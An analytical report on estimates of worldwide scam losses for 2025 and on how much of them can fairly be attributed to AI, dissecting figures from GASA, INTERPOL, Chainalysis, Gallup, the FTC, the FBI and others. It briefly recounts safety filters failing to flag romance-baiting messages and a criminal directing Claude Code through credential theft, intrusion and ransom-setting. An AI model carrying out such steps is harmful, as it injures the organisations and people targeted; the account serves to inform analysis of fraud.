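Safeguards have the most trouble with requests that are harmless in themselves. Millions of people translate affectionate messages for legitimate reasons, and their requests look the same as those from a scam compound. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, including one from OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. A filter that checks each message for harmful content won't flag a kind question about someone's day.

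AI companies can see more than a filter does because they can compare many conversations from the same account or group of accounts. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, according to Heiding and Lermen, and Anthropic has described similar work. OpenAI's total includes networks that had nothing to do with scams. A count of disrupted networks shows that criminals use these services, but it doesn't measure how many victims there were or how much they lost, and it depends on how hard the company looks. It also leaves out models that criminals run on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

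### From a click to a loss

The money that a scam takes depends on a chain of steps:

total loss = people contacted × share who respond × share of those who pay × average payment

Phishing experiments measure the share of people who respond. The romance-baiting experiment measured compliance with a request that cost nothing, and Squire's measured payments with imaginary money. A higher rate at one step raises total losses in proportion only if the rates at the other steps don't fall. If AI brings in twice as many responses but the additional people are more sceptical, or banks block more of their payments, losses won't double.

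People who click on a phishing email do not always lose money. In Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired physician clicked on an AI-written email sent as part of the experiment. He told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. Both cases would count as successes for the scammer in a click rate, although he lost nothing.

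The experiments can also understate the danger. Czybik and colleagues had to warn the university's staff that a phishing exercise was coming. Most studies gave the scammer only one attempt or a few days, whereas a real gang can keep trying for months, drop people who do not respond and concentrate on those who are lonely or wealthy. Much of the research also used models that were out of date by publication.

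AI can cut scammers' costs without increasing victims' losses. Suppose a gang takes $100,000 from its victims and spends $60,000 on labour. If AI halves the labour bill and changes nothing else, the gang's profit rises 75%, from $40,000 to $70,000, while its victims lose the same amount. Losses grow only when the gang uses its savings to contact more people, or when cheap tools attract new scammers. So a claim about profit, such as INTERPOL's statement in March 2026 that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable, cannot be converted into a share of the $442 billion.

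Even when a scammer certainly used AI, the AI may not account for the whole loss. Romance-baiting gangs were already taking large sums before they had ChatGPT, using scripts that workers copied and pasted, so a victim who was sent messages written by a language model might have lost just as much to a human writer. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare how much similar gangs take with and without it, but the gangs that adopt AI first may well be the ones that were already the most successful.

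## March 2026: INTERPOL adopts the figure and links it to AI

On 16 March 2026 INTERPOL, through which police forces in 196 countries exchange information, published its second worldwide study of fraud, the *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026). It contains both the $442 billion figure and the claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable. The first figure is GASA's and the second comes from a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments. Both changed meaning as INTERPOL and then the press repeated them.

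### What INTERPOL assessed

INTERPOL released the assessment in Vienna on the first day of the Global Fraud Summit, which it organised with the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. The document describes the main types of fraud and how they have changed since the first edition in 2024. INTERPOL also used it to make a case for more cooperation and to prepare for joint police action. On the same day, INTERPOL (2026) announced one such action, a task force called Operation Shadow Storm that will target the finances of scam centres. The British government funded both the assessment and the task force.

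Its material came from member countries, INTERPOL's own databases, international organisations, academics and companies. INTERPOL's financial crime centre supported more than 1,500 fraud cases over 2024 and 2025, with reported losses of $1.1 billion, about 0.25% of the $442 billion estimate.

INTERPOL also counted 54% more fraud-related Notices (alerts to all members, for example about a wanted person) and Diffusions (similar requests that one country sends directly to others) in 2025 than in 2024. It cites the increase as evidence both of the scale of the crisis and of better cooperation between police forces. Either could be true, but a count of police requests doesn't show whether fraud or police work increased.

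### The "high" risk rating

For its forecast, INTERPOL asked member countries how they expected fraud in their own countries to develop over the next three to five years. They chose from six answers, ranging from "no longer exist" to "increase significantly", and estimated the harm to the economy, society, health, governance and security. INTERPOL weighted the answers, rated the global risk "high" and forecast a significant escalation. It does not give the weights or the number of countries that replied.

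African and European countries rated the overall risk as high, while those in the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and the Middle East and North Africa rated it as moderate. Middle Eastern and North African countries expected fraud to level off. The moderate rating for Asia is odd because so many scam compounds are there, but countries may have been thinking of their own citizens' losses rather than those of victims abroad. The global rating could still come out as "high" if African and European members, roughly half of the total, supplied many of the replies or were given a lot of weight.

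INTERPOL expects the escalation "mainly due to increased availability of AI technology and low barriers to entry". The poll questions it describes were about trends and harm, not causes, so the emphasis on AI seems to come from its analysts' judgement, which may be sound, rather than from the poll.

INTERPOL could have reached the same conclusions without the $442 billion figure. It also ranks fraud among the world's five most threatening crimes, using a method that weighs criminals' capability, reach and impact.

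### One number, two publishers

INTERPOL describes the total in three ways. In the foreword, Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza mentions losses of "hundreds of billions of US dollars per year", which is about as precise as GASA's survey allows. In the key findings, INTERPOL writes that losses in 2025 "have been estimated at USD 442 billion". In the chapter on the scale of fraud, it warns that under-reporting makes the cost hard to estimate, then writes that "one estimate suggests" this total.

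Both statements that include the number have a footnote naming GASA, so INTERPOL's figure is the same as GASA's.

According to the longer footnote, INTERPOL consulted its source on 10 October 2025, almost twelve weeks before the end of the year, when nobody could have known the total for 2025. The footnote links to the press release in which the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) announced its report. That page mentions 42 markets and "the past 12 months", but not the $442 billion, so readers have to download the full report to check the number. INTERPOL isn't solely to blame for the phrase "global losses in 2025", because GASA had described its figure just as loosely.

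INTERPOL applied GASA's estimate of scam losses to financial fraud, which it defines as illegal activity that seeks financial gain by deceiving "an individual or entity". The definition excludes only fraud against governments. Its most frequently reported type is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier and get a company to send them money. One Singaporean firm wired $42.3 million to a fake supplier in 2024. INTERPOL also includes insurance fraud, which it says costs German insurers more than $7 billion a year. GASA asked adults how much money they themselves had lost, so its $442 billion estimate leaves out most of what companies lose to financial fraud.

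INTERPOL's press release doesn't mention the $442 billion, but journalists found it in the assessment. ThePrint's *Financial frauds cost global economy over USD 442 bn in 2025* (2026), a Press Trust of India article, cites INTERPOL and reports that over $442 billion "has been siphoned off from the global economy in 2025". "Siphoned off" is too strong for a total that includes money victims got back. Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025* also credits the assessment and does not mention GASA.

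Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes INTERPOL's cautious sentence in full, but there is no evidence for the rise in its headline. The World Economic Forum's *'Pig-butchering’ scams on the rise as technology amplifies financial fraud, INTERPOL warns* (2024) set INTERPOL's first edition beside the GASA estimate then in circulation, which was over $1 trillion. The total quoted with INTERPOL's reports therefore fell steeply between the two editions, largely because GASA changed its method.

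Three months later, The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark’s GDP* presented the single estimate as two. It attributed the $442 billion to INTERPOL and said the figure was "corroborated by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's own survey data", but the totals agree only because INTERPOL copied the Alliance's number. This is the most misleading of the changes, because agreement between police records and a survey would be real evidence.

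The link to AI came last. The assessment presents the losses and the growth of AI as separate findings, but the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Global Financial Fraud Reaches $442B, Driven by Autonomous AI Scams* presents AI as the cause of the losses.

| | GASA's survey | INTERPOL's assessment | Furthest version in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 months before the interview, roughly March 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
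| Places covered | 42 markets | The world | "The global economy" |
| Kind of crime | Scams on individual adults, with some card theft and blackmail | Financial fraud against people and companies | Financial fraud |
| Role of AI | No question about it | A separate finding, and a reason to expect growth | "Driven by autonomous AI scams" |
| Who made the estimate | GASA | GASA, in the footnotes | INTERPOL, "corroborated" by GASA |

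### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

In the first edition, in March 2024, INTERPOL (2024) had already written that AI, large language models and cryptocurrencies, together with criminal services for hire, made sophisticated fraud possible at little cost and without much technical skill. In the second edition, INTERPOL added that AI-enabled schemes "are estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable" than others. The press release replaced "are estimated to be" with "is".

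The footnote cites a blog post of 13 January 2026 by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments for governments, banks and exchanges. Asia Times reprinted much of the post. Jacqueline Burns Koven, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, gave the same figures to a US Senate committee a day after the post appeared, in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026).

Chainalysis uses blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. It groups the wallets that belong to one scam and adds up what they receive. It also knows the wallets of some Chinese vendors, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Chainalysis counted a scam as AI-enabled if its wallets had a visible link to one of these vendors, then compared these scams with all the others.

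| | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The 4.5 is a ratio of revenue, but INTERPOL changed "revenue" to "profitable", which changes the meaning of the result. Chainalysis did not measure what the scams spent on workers, software, advertising or money laundering. A gang with 4.5 times the revenue and five times the staff of a smaller rival would bring in less revenue per worker.

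Even as a measure of revenue, the number depends on the choice of average. Median daily revenue would have given a ratio of about nine. The ratios may differ because the linked scams had been running for a shorter time, or because a few very large scams raise the average for those without links.

### Do AI tools make scams bigger, or do big scams buy AI tools?

Chainalysis attributes the gap to AI. It takes the greater number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, and the higher revenue as a sign that AI makes them more persuasive. The company's own figures give little support to the second claim. The linked scams have about nine times the daily revenue and about nine times the transfers, so revenue per transfer is similar in both groups. This comparison is rough because it divides a median by a mean, but it suggests that the linked scams receive more payments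 rather than larger ones. Better persuasion could explain the extra payments, but so could contacting more people or having more staff.

Chainalysis compared scams that had bought AI tools with different scams that apparently had not, so its result does not show "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", as The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* claims. The buyers were probably larger from the start. A gang with hundreds of workers and victims in ten countries has more use for face-swapping software than a lone scammer, and more money to pay for it. A large scam also makes more payments, so Chainalysis is more likely to spot one to an AI vendor.

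An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI tools have no effect on what scammers earn, and that ten large gangs take $5 million each while 100 small ones take $500,000 each. Eight of the large gangs and eight of the small ones buy AI tools with cryptocurrency. The 16 buyers then average $2.75 million and the 94 others about $596,000. The ratio is 4.6, slightly higher than the one Chainalysis found, even though the tools had no effect.

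Two other figures in the same analysis suggest that the size of the operation explains much of the difference. Burns Koven reports that scams using phishing kits are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that scams buying social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. Some of these kits probably cost less than $500, so if buying one multiplied a scammer's income by several hundred, almost every scammer would do it. It is much more likely that industrial operations buy kits and accounts while small scammers often don't, and the same explanation would apply to AI.

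The measured gap could also be too small, because Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers pay for AI through ordinary channels, which leave no trace on a blockchain. All the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT every day, and a gang that pays for it by card would be counted in the group without a link. If AI does raise revenue, such gangs would raise that group's revenue and narrow the gap. A payment to a vendor also doesn't prove that the gang used the tool, or used it on the victims who paid. So the true effect of AI could be larger than 4.5, smaller, or close to nothing.

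Chainalysis may have the data for a better test. Blockchain transfers are dated, so it could measure how a scam's revenue changed after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare that with the change at scams of similar size that never paid one. This wouldn't prove that AI raised revenue, since gangs may buy tools because they are already growing, but it would control for the most obvious differences in size. Neither the published analysis nor the testimony includes such a comparison. Chainalysis also sells a fraud-prevention product that uses AI, which Burns Koven recommended to the senators by name.

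### Why the ratio can't be applied to $442 billion

Chainalysis studied only scams that receive cryptocurrency. It counted at least $14 billion in losses to these scams in 2025 and expects the total to exceed $17 billion as it identifies more wallets. These amounts are 3% to 4% of GASA's figure. The ratio doesn't cover, for example, fake shops paid by card or tax scams paid by bank transfer.

Even if it held for every kind of scam, one would need to know how many scams use AI. If *p* is the share of scams linked to AI, and these take 4.5 times as much as the rest, their share of all the money is

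4.5*p* ÷ (4.5*p* + 1 − *p*)

The result is 19% if *p* is 5%, 53% if *p* is 20%, and 82% if *p* is 50%. Neither Chainalysis text gives *p*. The 76% that appears in both is the share of AI-linked scams that fall in the group with both high daily revenue and many transfers, not *p*.

Even if *p* were known, it would give only the money taken by scams that use AI, not the money that AI adds. In the invented example, the 16 buyers take $44 million of the gangs' combined $100 million. A headline could truthfully attribute 44% of losses to "AI-enabled scams" even if AI had added nothing to victims' losses.

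### The evidence for scams run by AI agents

INTERPOL also writes that AI agents can now "autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes". It lists the steps: researching victims, harvesting credentials, breaking into systems, selecting valuable data, calculating the best ransom and composing alarming ransom notes. These steps describe hacking and extortion, whereas scams such as fake shops and romance fraud don't require breaking into a network or demanding a ransom.

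In the footnote, INTERPOL cites as its example Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which described how criminals had misused the company's AI model, Claude. The list matches one case in that report almost step by step. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find targets, steal credentials and get into networks. Claude also helped choose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote "visually alarming ransom notes", according to the passages quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

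The operation hit at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, with ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, The Japan Times (2025) reported. It was hacking followed by extortion. The attackers threatened the victims' data and did not have to deceive them into paying. Anthropic lists the case under data extortion and has a separate chapter on AI-enhanced fraud. The case isn't a scam in the sense used here, and it is a poor fit for INTERPOL's own definition, which requires deception.

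It is less clear how autonomous the agent was. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", but also that one person could now do a sophisticated team's work "with the assistance of agentic systems". Together these remarks describe a person who started and directed the crime while Claude did most of the technical work. That greatly increases what one criminal can do, though it falls short of a machine planning and committing fraud by itself.

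The example of fully automated fraud that INTERPOL cited in March was a case of extortion. INTERPOL may still have been right about where scams are heading, as Squire's later experiment with simulated buyers suggests.

The press then combined the two weakest claims. Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) states in a summary point that scammers use agentic AI to run complete campaigns, "increasing profitability by 4.5 times". The vendors in Chainalysis's analysis sold face swaps, deepfakes and language models, and the ratio did not measure the effect of agentic AI.

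INTERPOL has better evidence for less dramatic uses of AI. Member countries reported fake kidnappings, in which criminals send AI-made pictures of a relative and demand a ransom. Every region reported AI-made images in recent cases of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual pictures. These reports come from police forces that handled the cases, so they establish that such crimes happen in many places, but INTERPOL does not say how many cases there were or how much victims lost.

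It also describes a growing form of fraud that needs no AI. In West and Central Africa, networks posing as sales companies recruit students and unemployed young people with promises of work or study abroad, then force them to recruit their own families and friends. The networks rely on messaging apps, mobile money and trust between relatives.

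## Other counts of 2025 losses, and the share traced to AI

INTERPOL took its total from GASA, but other organisations published their own figures for 2025 between March and July 2026. These include a survey of Americans, complaint data from the United States and Australia, and a United Nations estimate for part of Asia and the Pacific. Two of these sources also report how often victims connected a scam with AI, which GASA did not ask about in its 2025 survey.

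### Gallup's survey of Americans

The polling company Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. Its partner, the Stop Scams Alliance, brought together the funders, including JPMorganChase, AT&T, Match Group, Meta and Feedzai. Meta and Feedzai have also worked with GASA, so the two surveys' funding partly overlaps, but their sampling methods differ. Gallup recruits its panel mainly by calling random telephone numbers, which makes this a probability sample. It also sent paper questionnaires to panel members without an email address, while GASA's online panels missed people who are offline.

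Gallup asked about the calendar year 2025 and defined a scam as being deceived into losing money. It told respondents to leave out identity theft, fraudulent card charges and card skimming unless somebody had personally tricked them, and it dropped cases in which the victim lost nothing. This definition is narrower than the one used here, which includes victims who gave up only information, but it excludes the card thefts that GASA's survey counted.

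In the survey, 6% of adults said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, and another 4% said someone else in their household had. Each affected household described only its most costly scam. The median loss was $500, and half the losses were between $125 and $2,000.

Gallup gives two different means. Across all the scams that respondents described, the mean was $5,578. For the national total, however, Gallup used only the cases in which the respondent was the victim, because it was scaling up to the number of adults rather than households. The mean for those cases was $4,371:

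5.8% × 267,241,508 adults × $4,371 = $68 billion

With the better-known $5,578, the result would have been $86 billion.

Only about 300 respondents were victims themselves, and Gallup doesn't mention trimming extreme answers, so a single loss of $100,000 would add about $5 billion to the total. Gallup estimated a 95% interval of $33 billion to $114 billion by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the answers. It nevertheless writes that losses totalled "at least $68 billion", because it left out second scams in the same household and scams on minors. Those omissions lower the estimate, but the true figure could still be well below $68 billion if the sample happened to include a few large losses. The total also includes money that victims later recovered, although in two thirds of cases they recovered nothing.

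### Why the match with GASA proves little

GASA's total for the United States was $64.8 billion, only 5% lower. The two surveys reached these totals very differently.

| | GASA | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About March 2024 to March 2025 | Calendar year 2025 |
| Sample | 2,500 people from online panels | 5,173 people from a probability panel |
| Share who lost money | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| Mean loss | $1,087 | $4,371 |
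| Largest answers | Top 2–5% removed | No removal mentioned |
| Total | $64.8 billion | $68 billion |

GASA's and Gallup's totals agree because two large differences happen to cancel out. GASA's loss rate is almost four times Gallup's, but its mean loss is a quarter of Gallup's. Combining GASA's loss rate with Gallup's mean would give about $260 billion, and combining Gallup's loss rate with GASA's mean would give $17 billion.

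Trimming can explain much of the gap between the means, but the gap between the loss rates is harder to explain. GASA counted identity theft, which Gallup measured separately and found had affected 6% of adults in 2025. Even if none of those adults were also scam victims, adding them would raise Gallup's rate only to about 12%, little more than half of GASA's.

Gallup also asked whether people had ever lost money to a scam as adults, and 24% said yes. A separate poll, described in the Associated Press' *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (2026), found that about three in ten had ever lost money or personal information. GASA's rate for a single year is nearly as high as Gallup's rate for a lifetime. People forget small losses from long ago, so the lifetime figure is probably too low. But if both surveys were right, nearly everyone who remembers ever losing money to a scam would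 have lost some in the past 12 months. It is much more likely that GASA's rate is too high.

Gallup's interval is also so wide that any GASA total between $33 billion and $114 billion would have appeared consistent with it. The survey is evidence against much larger figures, such as the $159 billion that GASA published for the United States in 2023, unless Gallup's sample missed a few enormous losses. A sample with about 300 victims could have missed them, and bootstrapping can't correct for this because it only reuses losses already in the sample.

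### Complaints in the United States

Americans filed 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee in March. For 2024, they filed 2.6 million reports, with losses of over $12 billion. About half of the money reported lost for 2025 went to investment scams. The FTC attributes the growth since 2020 largely to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

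The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives a higher total of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, from just over a million complaints. The total includes losses from other crimes, such as data breaches, and losses by companies, with $3 billion from business email compromise alone. The FBI classes $17.7 billion of the total as fraud.

Adding the FBI's and FTC's totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints, along with reports from nearly 180 other sources.

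Gallup's results help explain why both totals are so far below $68 billion. Victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 3% of scams with losses under $125 and 20% of those with losses of $2,000 or more, so complaints cover a larger share of the money lost than of the cases.

### The FTC's correction for under-reporting

In a report on fraud against older adults, the FTC (2025) estimated how much Americans of all ages really lost in 2024. It divided the reported losses by the share of losses that it assumed victims report. The shares come from a 2020 study by the economist Devesh Raval, who compared the victims in nine FTC court cases with the people who had complained about the same companies. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the mean loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. Applied to the losses reported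 for 2024, these rates give

$154 million ÷ 2.0% + $12.6 billion ÷ 6.7% ≈ $196 billion

The weakness is in the second term. None of the nine cases had a mean loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size make up 93% of the reported money. The FTC therefore also worked out the opposite extreme, in which everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it:

$154 million ÷ 2.0% + $791 million ÷ 6.7% + $11.8 billion ÷ 100% ≈ $31 billion

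The highest estimate is six times the lowest, entirely because of one unknown number. The totals below use different values for that number and keep the FTC's other assumptions.

| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | Total losses in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 100% | $31 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 20% | $79 billion |
| 6.7% | $196 billion |

Gallup's reporting rate of 20% for losses of $2,000 or more would give an estimate of about $79 billion. This estimate is rough because only 59 of Gallup's respondents described a scam that the victim had reported to a federal agency, and the FTC also receives complaints through state agencies and companies. Still, Gallup's rate is better evidence about large losses than nine court cases that included no large losses.

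Accounts of the FTC's estimate have tended to omit the lower end of the range. In its testimony, the FTC told Congress only that losses in 2024 could be "as high as $195.9 billion". By September, Fortune was reporting that the FTC "estimates that real losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion", presenting the upper limit as the estimate.

In an October 2026 report, the FTC estimated how much people aged 60 and over lost to fraud in 2025. They had reported losses of $3 billion, and the FTC put the true figure at up to $119.5 billion. News reports differ slightly on the low end of the range. *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026) gives $13.3 billion, and *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives $13.5 billion. The high end for older adults alone exceeds the top of Gallup's interval for all adults.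 Either Gallup's sample missed a great many huge losses, or people who lose large sums report them far more often than 6.7% of the time. The second explanation seems likelier, but huge losses are rare enough for the first to matter too. Only 6% of the older people who reported a loss had lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the money.

The United States has no government-wide estimate of scam losses. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that agencies develop one, along with a definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

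### Australia, where the gap with GASA is widest

Australia has unusually complete complaint data because its government combines reports from several organisations. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at A$2.18 billion, 7.8% more than in 2024, from 481,523 reports. The largest source is an exchange run for the banks, so a victim who told only a participating bank can still appear in the total. The Centre looks for duplicates, for example by matching names and amounts. It subtracted A$438 million for 2025, without which the total would have been 20% higher. Some double counting remains because the banks' data don't identify customers.

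GASA's survey implies that Australians lost roughly A$18 billion, about eight times the combined reported losses. In the survey, 22% of adults in Oceania had lost money to scams, and the mean loss in Australia was about A$3,700. The estimate applies both figures to Australia's roughly 22 million adults.

Under-reporting is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that 2.7% of Australians, or 596,600 people, experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, and that 71% of them notified an authority or heard from one. The National Anti-Scam Centre thinks many of the others lost little or nothing. Even if all 596,600 had lost as much as the average person who reported a loss, about A$7,900, the total would be A$4.7 billion, about a quarter of the figure implied by GASA. As in the United States, the main difference is that GASA counts more victims. Its mean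 loss is also smaller, but in Australia not by enough to offset the higher number of victims.

### The United Nations estimate for Asia and the Pacific

In July 2026 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that people in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to scams in 2025. The headline of AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026) uses the lower end, converted into Singapore dollars. The estimate counts what residents of the region lost, regardless of who scammed them, so it doesn't measure the income of the region's scam compounds, which also target Europeans and Americans.

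The range equals 20% to 26% of GASA's $442 billion, for an area that includes China but not India. That makes a worldwide total in the hundreds of billions plausible, but the range can't be used to check GASA's figure for any one country. UNODC also says that gangs use generative AI to create content, and it expects them to adopt AI agents that find victims and launder cryptocurrency with less supervision. It does not attribute a share of the losses to AI.

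### How often AI came up

In Gallup's survey, 472 respondents said that they or a household member had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup asked them whether the scam had included any of a list of features, and 12% said yes to "AI or a deepfake". That is fewer than 60 scams, and the margin of error on the 12% is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Some respondents were describing a scam on a spouse or parent, and may never have seen the messages or heard the call.

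The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report for 2025. It labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The label means only that the information in the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The FBI's share of cases is much lower than Gallup's partly because Gallup asked everybody about AI, while the FBI counts only complaints that mention it. The FBI's total also includes crimes such as data breaches, in which the victim may have had no contact with the criminal.

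The shares vary widely by type of crime.

| Type of crime | Share of complaints that refer to AI | Share of losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and family emergencies | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech support | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% |
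| All complaints | 2.2% | 4.3% |

AI-related complaints have a mean loss of about $40,000, twice that of the others. Most of the difference arises because these complaints are concentrated in investment scams, where losses are large with or without AI. Among investment complaints, the mean is $145,000 for those that refer to AI and $117,000 for those that do not, a gap of 24%. In romance and tech support scams, the AI-related complaints have the lower mean. These small differences fit Chainalysis's figures, in which scams linked to AI vendors received many more payments than other scams but not much larger ones.

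These comparisons use the FBI's breakdown by type, which covers only about 60% of the AI-related complaints but nearly 90% of their losses.

### Why the count is not a minimum

SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, argues that the true figure must be higher than $893 million because victims often don't notice AI. The FBI makes a similar argument about investment scams. It compares the $632 million in AI-related losses with total investment scam losses of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap doesn't show this, because it would be just as large if most investment scammers had not used AI.

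The count can also be too high, because a complaint can mention AI when the scammer used none. Sometimes AI is the product being sold. The FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about how much customers could earn with their AI products. Someone who paid for an "AI trading bot" that did not exist would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if the seller wrote every message by hand. This error is most likely in investment scams, which account for 71% of the AI-related losses.

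The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's figures for under-reporting. It puts the total at $148.2 billion and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both are about seven times the reported amounts, so AI's share necessarily stays at roughly 4%. The total already includes the $6.3 billion, although the Federation writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". In the FBI's data, "AI-related" is a label attached to complaints about investment fraud, extortion and other crimes.

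### What a victim can notice

Victims may notice a strange face on a video call, but they don't see the scammer use a chatbot to translate a message, choose a target or write the code for a fake website. Websites that collected financial or personal information featured in 40% of the scams in Gallup's survey, and visitors can't tell from such a page whether a person or an AI tool built it. Workers in scam compounds routinely use ChatGPT, so many of their victims presumably read AI-written text without suspecting it.

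Victims may also blame AI when the scammer used none. Saying "it was a deepfake" may be less embarrassing than admitting they believed an ordinary caller, and people who have read about cloned voices may wrongly suspect they heard one.

The share who say yes combines both kinds of answer:

share who report AI = true share × share of its victims who notice + (1 − true share) × share of other victims who wrongly suspect it

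Gallup's 12% is compatible with very different true shares. Gallup would get 12% if AI played a part in 60% of scams, 20% of those victims noticed it, and no other victims suspected it. It would also get 12% if AI played a part in only 4% of scams, 60% of those victims noticed it, and 10% of the other victims wrongly suspected it. Nobody has measured how often real victims miss AI or wrongly suspect it. To do so, researchers would need to ask victims what they had noticed in scams where investigators had recovered the scammers' own records.

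### From cases to money, and from money to cause

Even a correct count of AI-aided scams would not give their share of the losses. In Gallup's data, the median scam cost $500 and the mean scam $5,578. If the 12% of scams reported to involve AI all cost the median amount, they would account for about 1% of the money lost. If they were the costliest 12%, they could account for up to 93%. Gallup did not publish separate losses for these scams, and an estimate based on fewer than 60 of them would have been very uncertain.

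For the same reason, multiplying the $442 billion by one of these percentages doesn't give AI's part in it. Gallup's 12% would give $53 billion, but it is a share of cases, not of money. The FBI's 4.3% would give $19 billion, but that applies a share from American complaints, which include crimes against companies, to people in 41 other markets.

Neither percentage shows how much AI added to losses, as the FBI's figures for "distress" scams illustrate. Victims reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to these scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. The trick is older than voice cloning, and some of these victims would have paid a caller who just sobbed and claimed to be a grandchild, but no one can tell from a complaint which ones.

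Losses reported to the FTC and the FBI were already rising quickly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and neither total grew faster once chatbots became widely available. Losses reported to the FTC roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, from about $3 billion to nearly $9 billion, and then rose by about 80% over the next three years. The FBI's totals grew by a factor of 2.5 in the first period and 2.0 in the second. The trend therefore doesn't reveal an effect of AI, though Fortune writes that huge advances in AI and cryptocurrency are fuelling the rising cost of scams in the United States.

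In Australia, reported losses fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2025, from A$3.1 billion to A$2.18 billion, although scammers could use the same AI tools there. Over those years, Australia set up a National Anti-Scam Centre, and its telephone companies blocked large numbers of scam calls and texts. Reported losses depend on measures like these, on how readily people report scams and on how much money they have to invest. AI may still have made American losses higher, and the Australian decline smaller, than they would otherwise have been, but these totals don't isolate its effect.

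## GASA's stricter method of 2026 and its new estimates

GASA had already stopped using the method behind the $442 billion estimate when Bloomberg reported the figure on 10 October 2026. It had announced a new method on 19 May, calling it "more conservative but more reliable". It published results for single countries over the following months and the *Global State of Scams 2026* on 19 November. In the new global survey, 9% of adults had lost money to scams in the past 12 months, compared with 23% a year earlier.

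### From one question to a series of checks

In 2025, GASA took each respondent's loss from a single question about the total amount. In 2026, a loss counts only after several steps:

1. Respondents say whether they encountered a scam in the past 12 months.
2. Those who did choose the types from a detailed list, or add one that is missing.
3. Those who interacted with a scammer say whether they lost money, either by paying directly or because somebody used information they had shared.
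4. Those who lost money pick a range for the amount. If the range falls in the top half of the losses reported in 2025, they confirm or change it.
5. They enter the exact amount, and those in the top half again confirm or change it.
6. GASA removes answers that contradict each other, and losses larger than a year's household income unless the respondent went into debt or gives a fitting explanation.

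The first three steps separate encountering a scam from losing money to one, which the 2025 question about scam types did not do clearly. They also filter out careless answers. Someone who clicks yes or no at random would be counted as a victim half the time after one question, but one time in eight after three. The steps should also exclude card skimming, because its victims never shared anything with the thief. But GASA still has a category for identity theft, so some of these cases may remain.

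The ranges in step 4 catch typing errors, since an extra zero usually puts the exact amount outside the range. GASA asks people to confirm only large amounts, which is reasonable because mistakenly large answers distort the average most. But somebody who picks too low a range by mistake is not asked to confirm it, so the corrections will lower the average more often than they raise it.

GASA's description of the new method doesn't mention the automatic removal of the top 2–5% of amounts, so the income test seems to have replaced it. The new rule is better because it is based on whether a loss is believable, not only on whether it is large. The man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings could stay in the calculation by explaining what happened. Still, the test is hardest on retired people, whose savings can equal many years of income. It also lets through a false report of a $60,000 loss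 from a household that earns $100,000.

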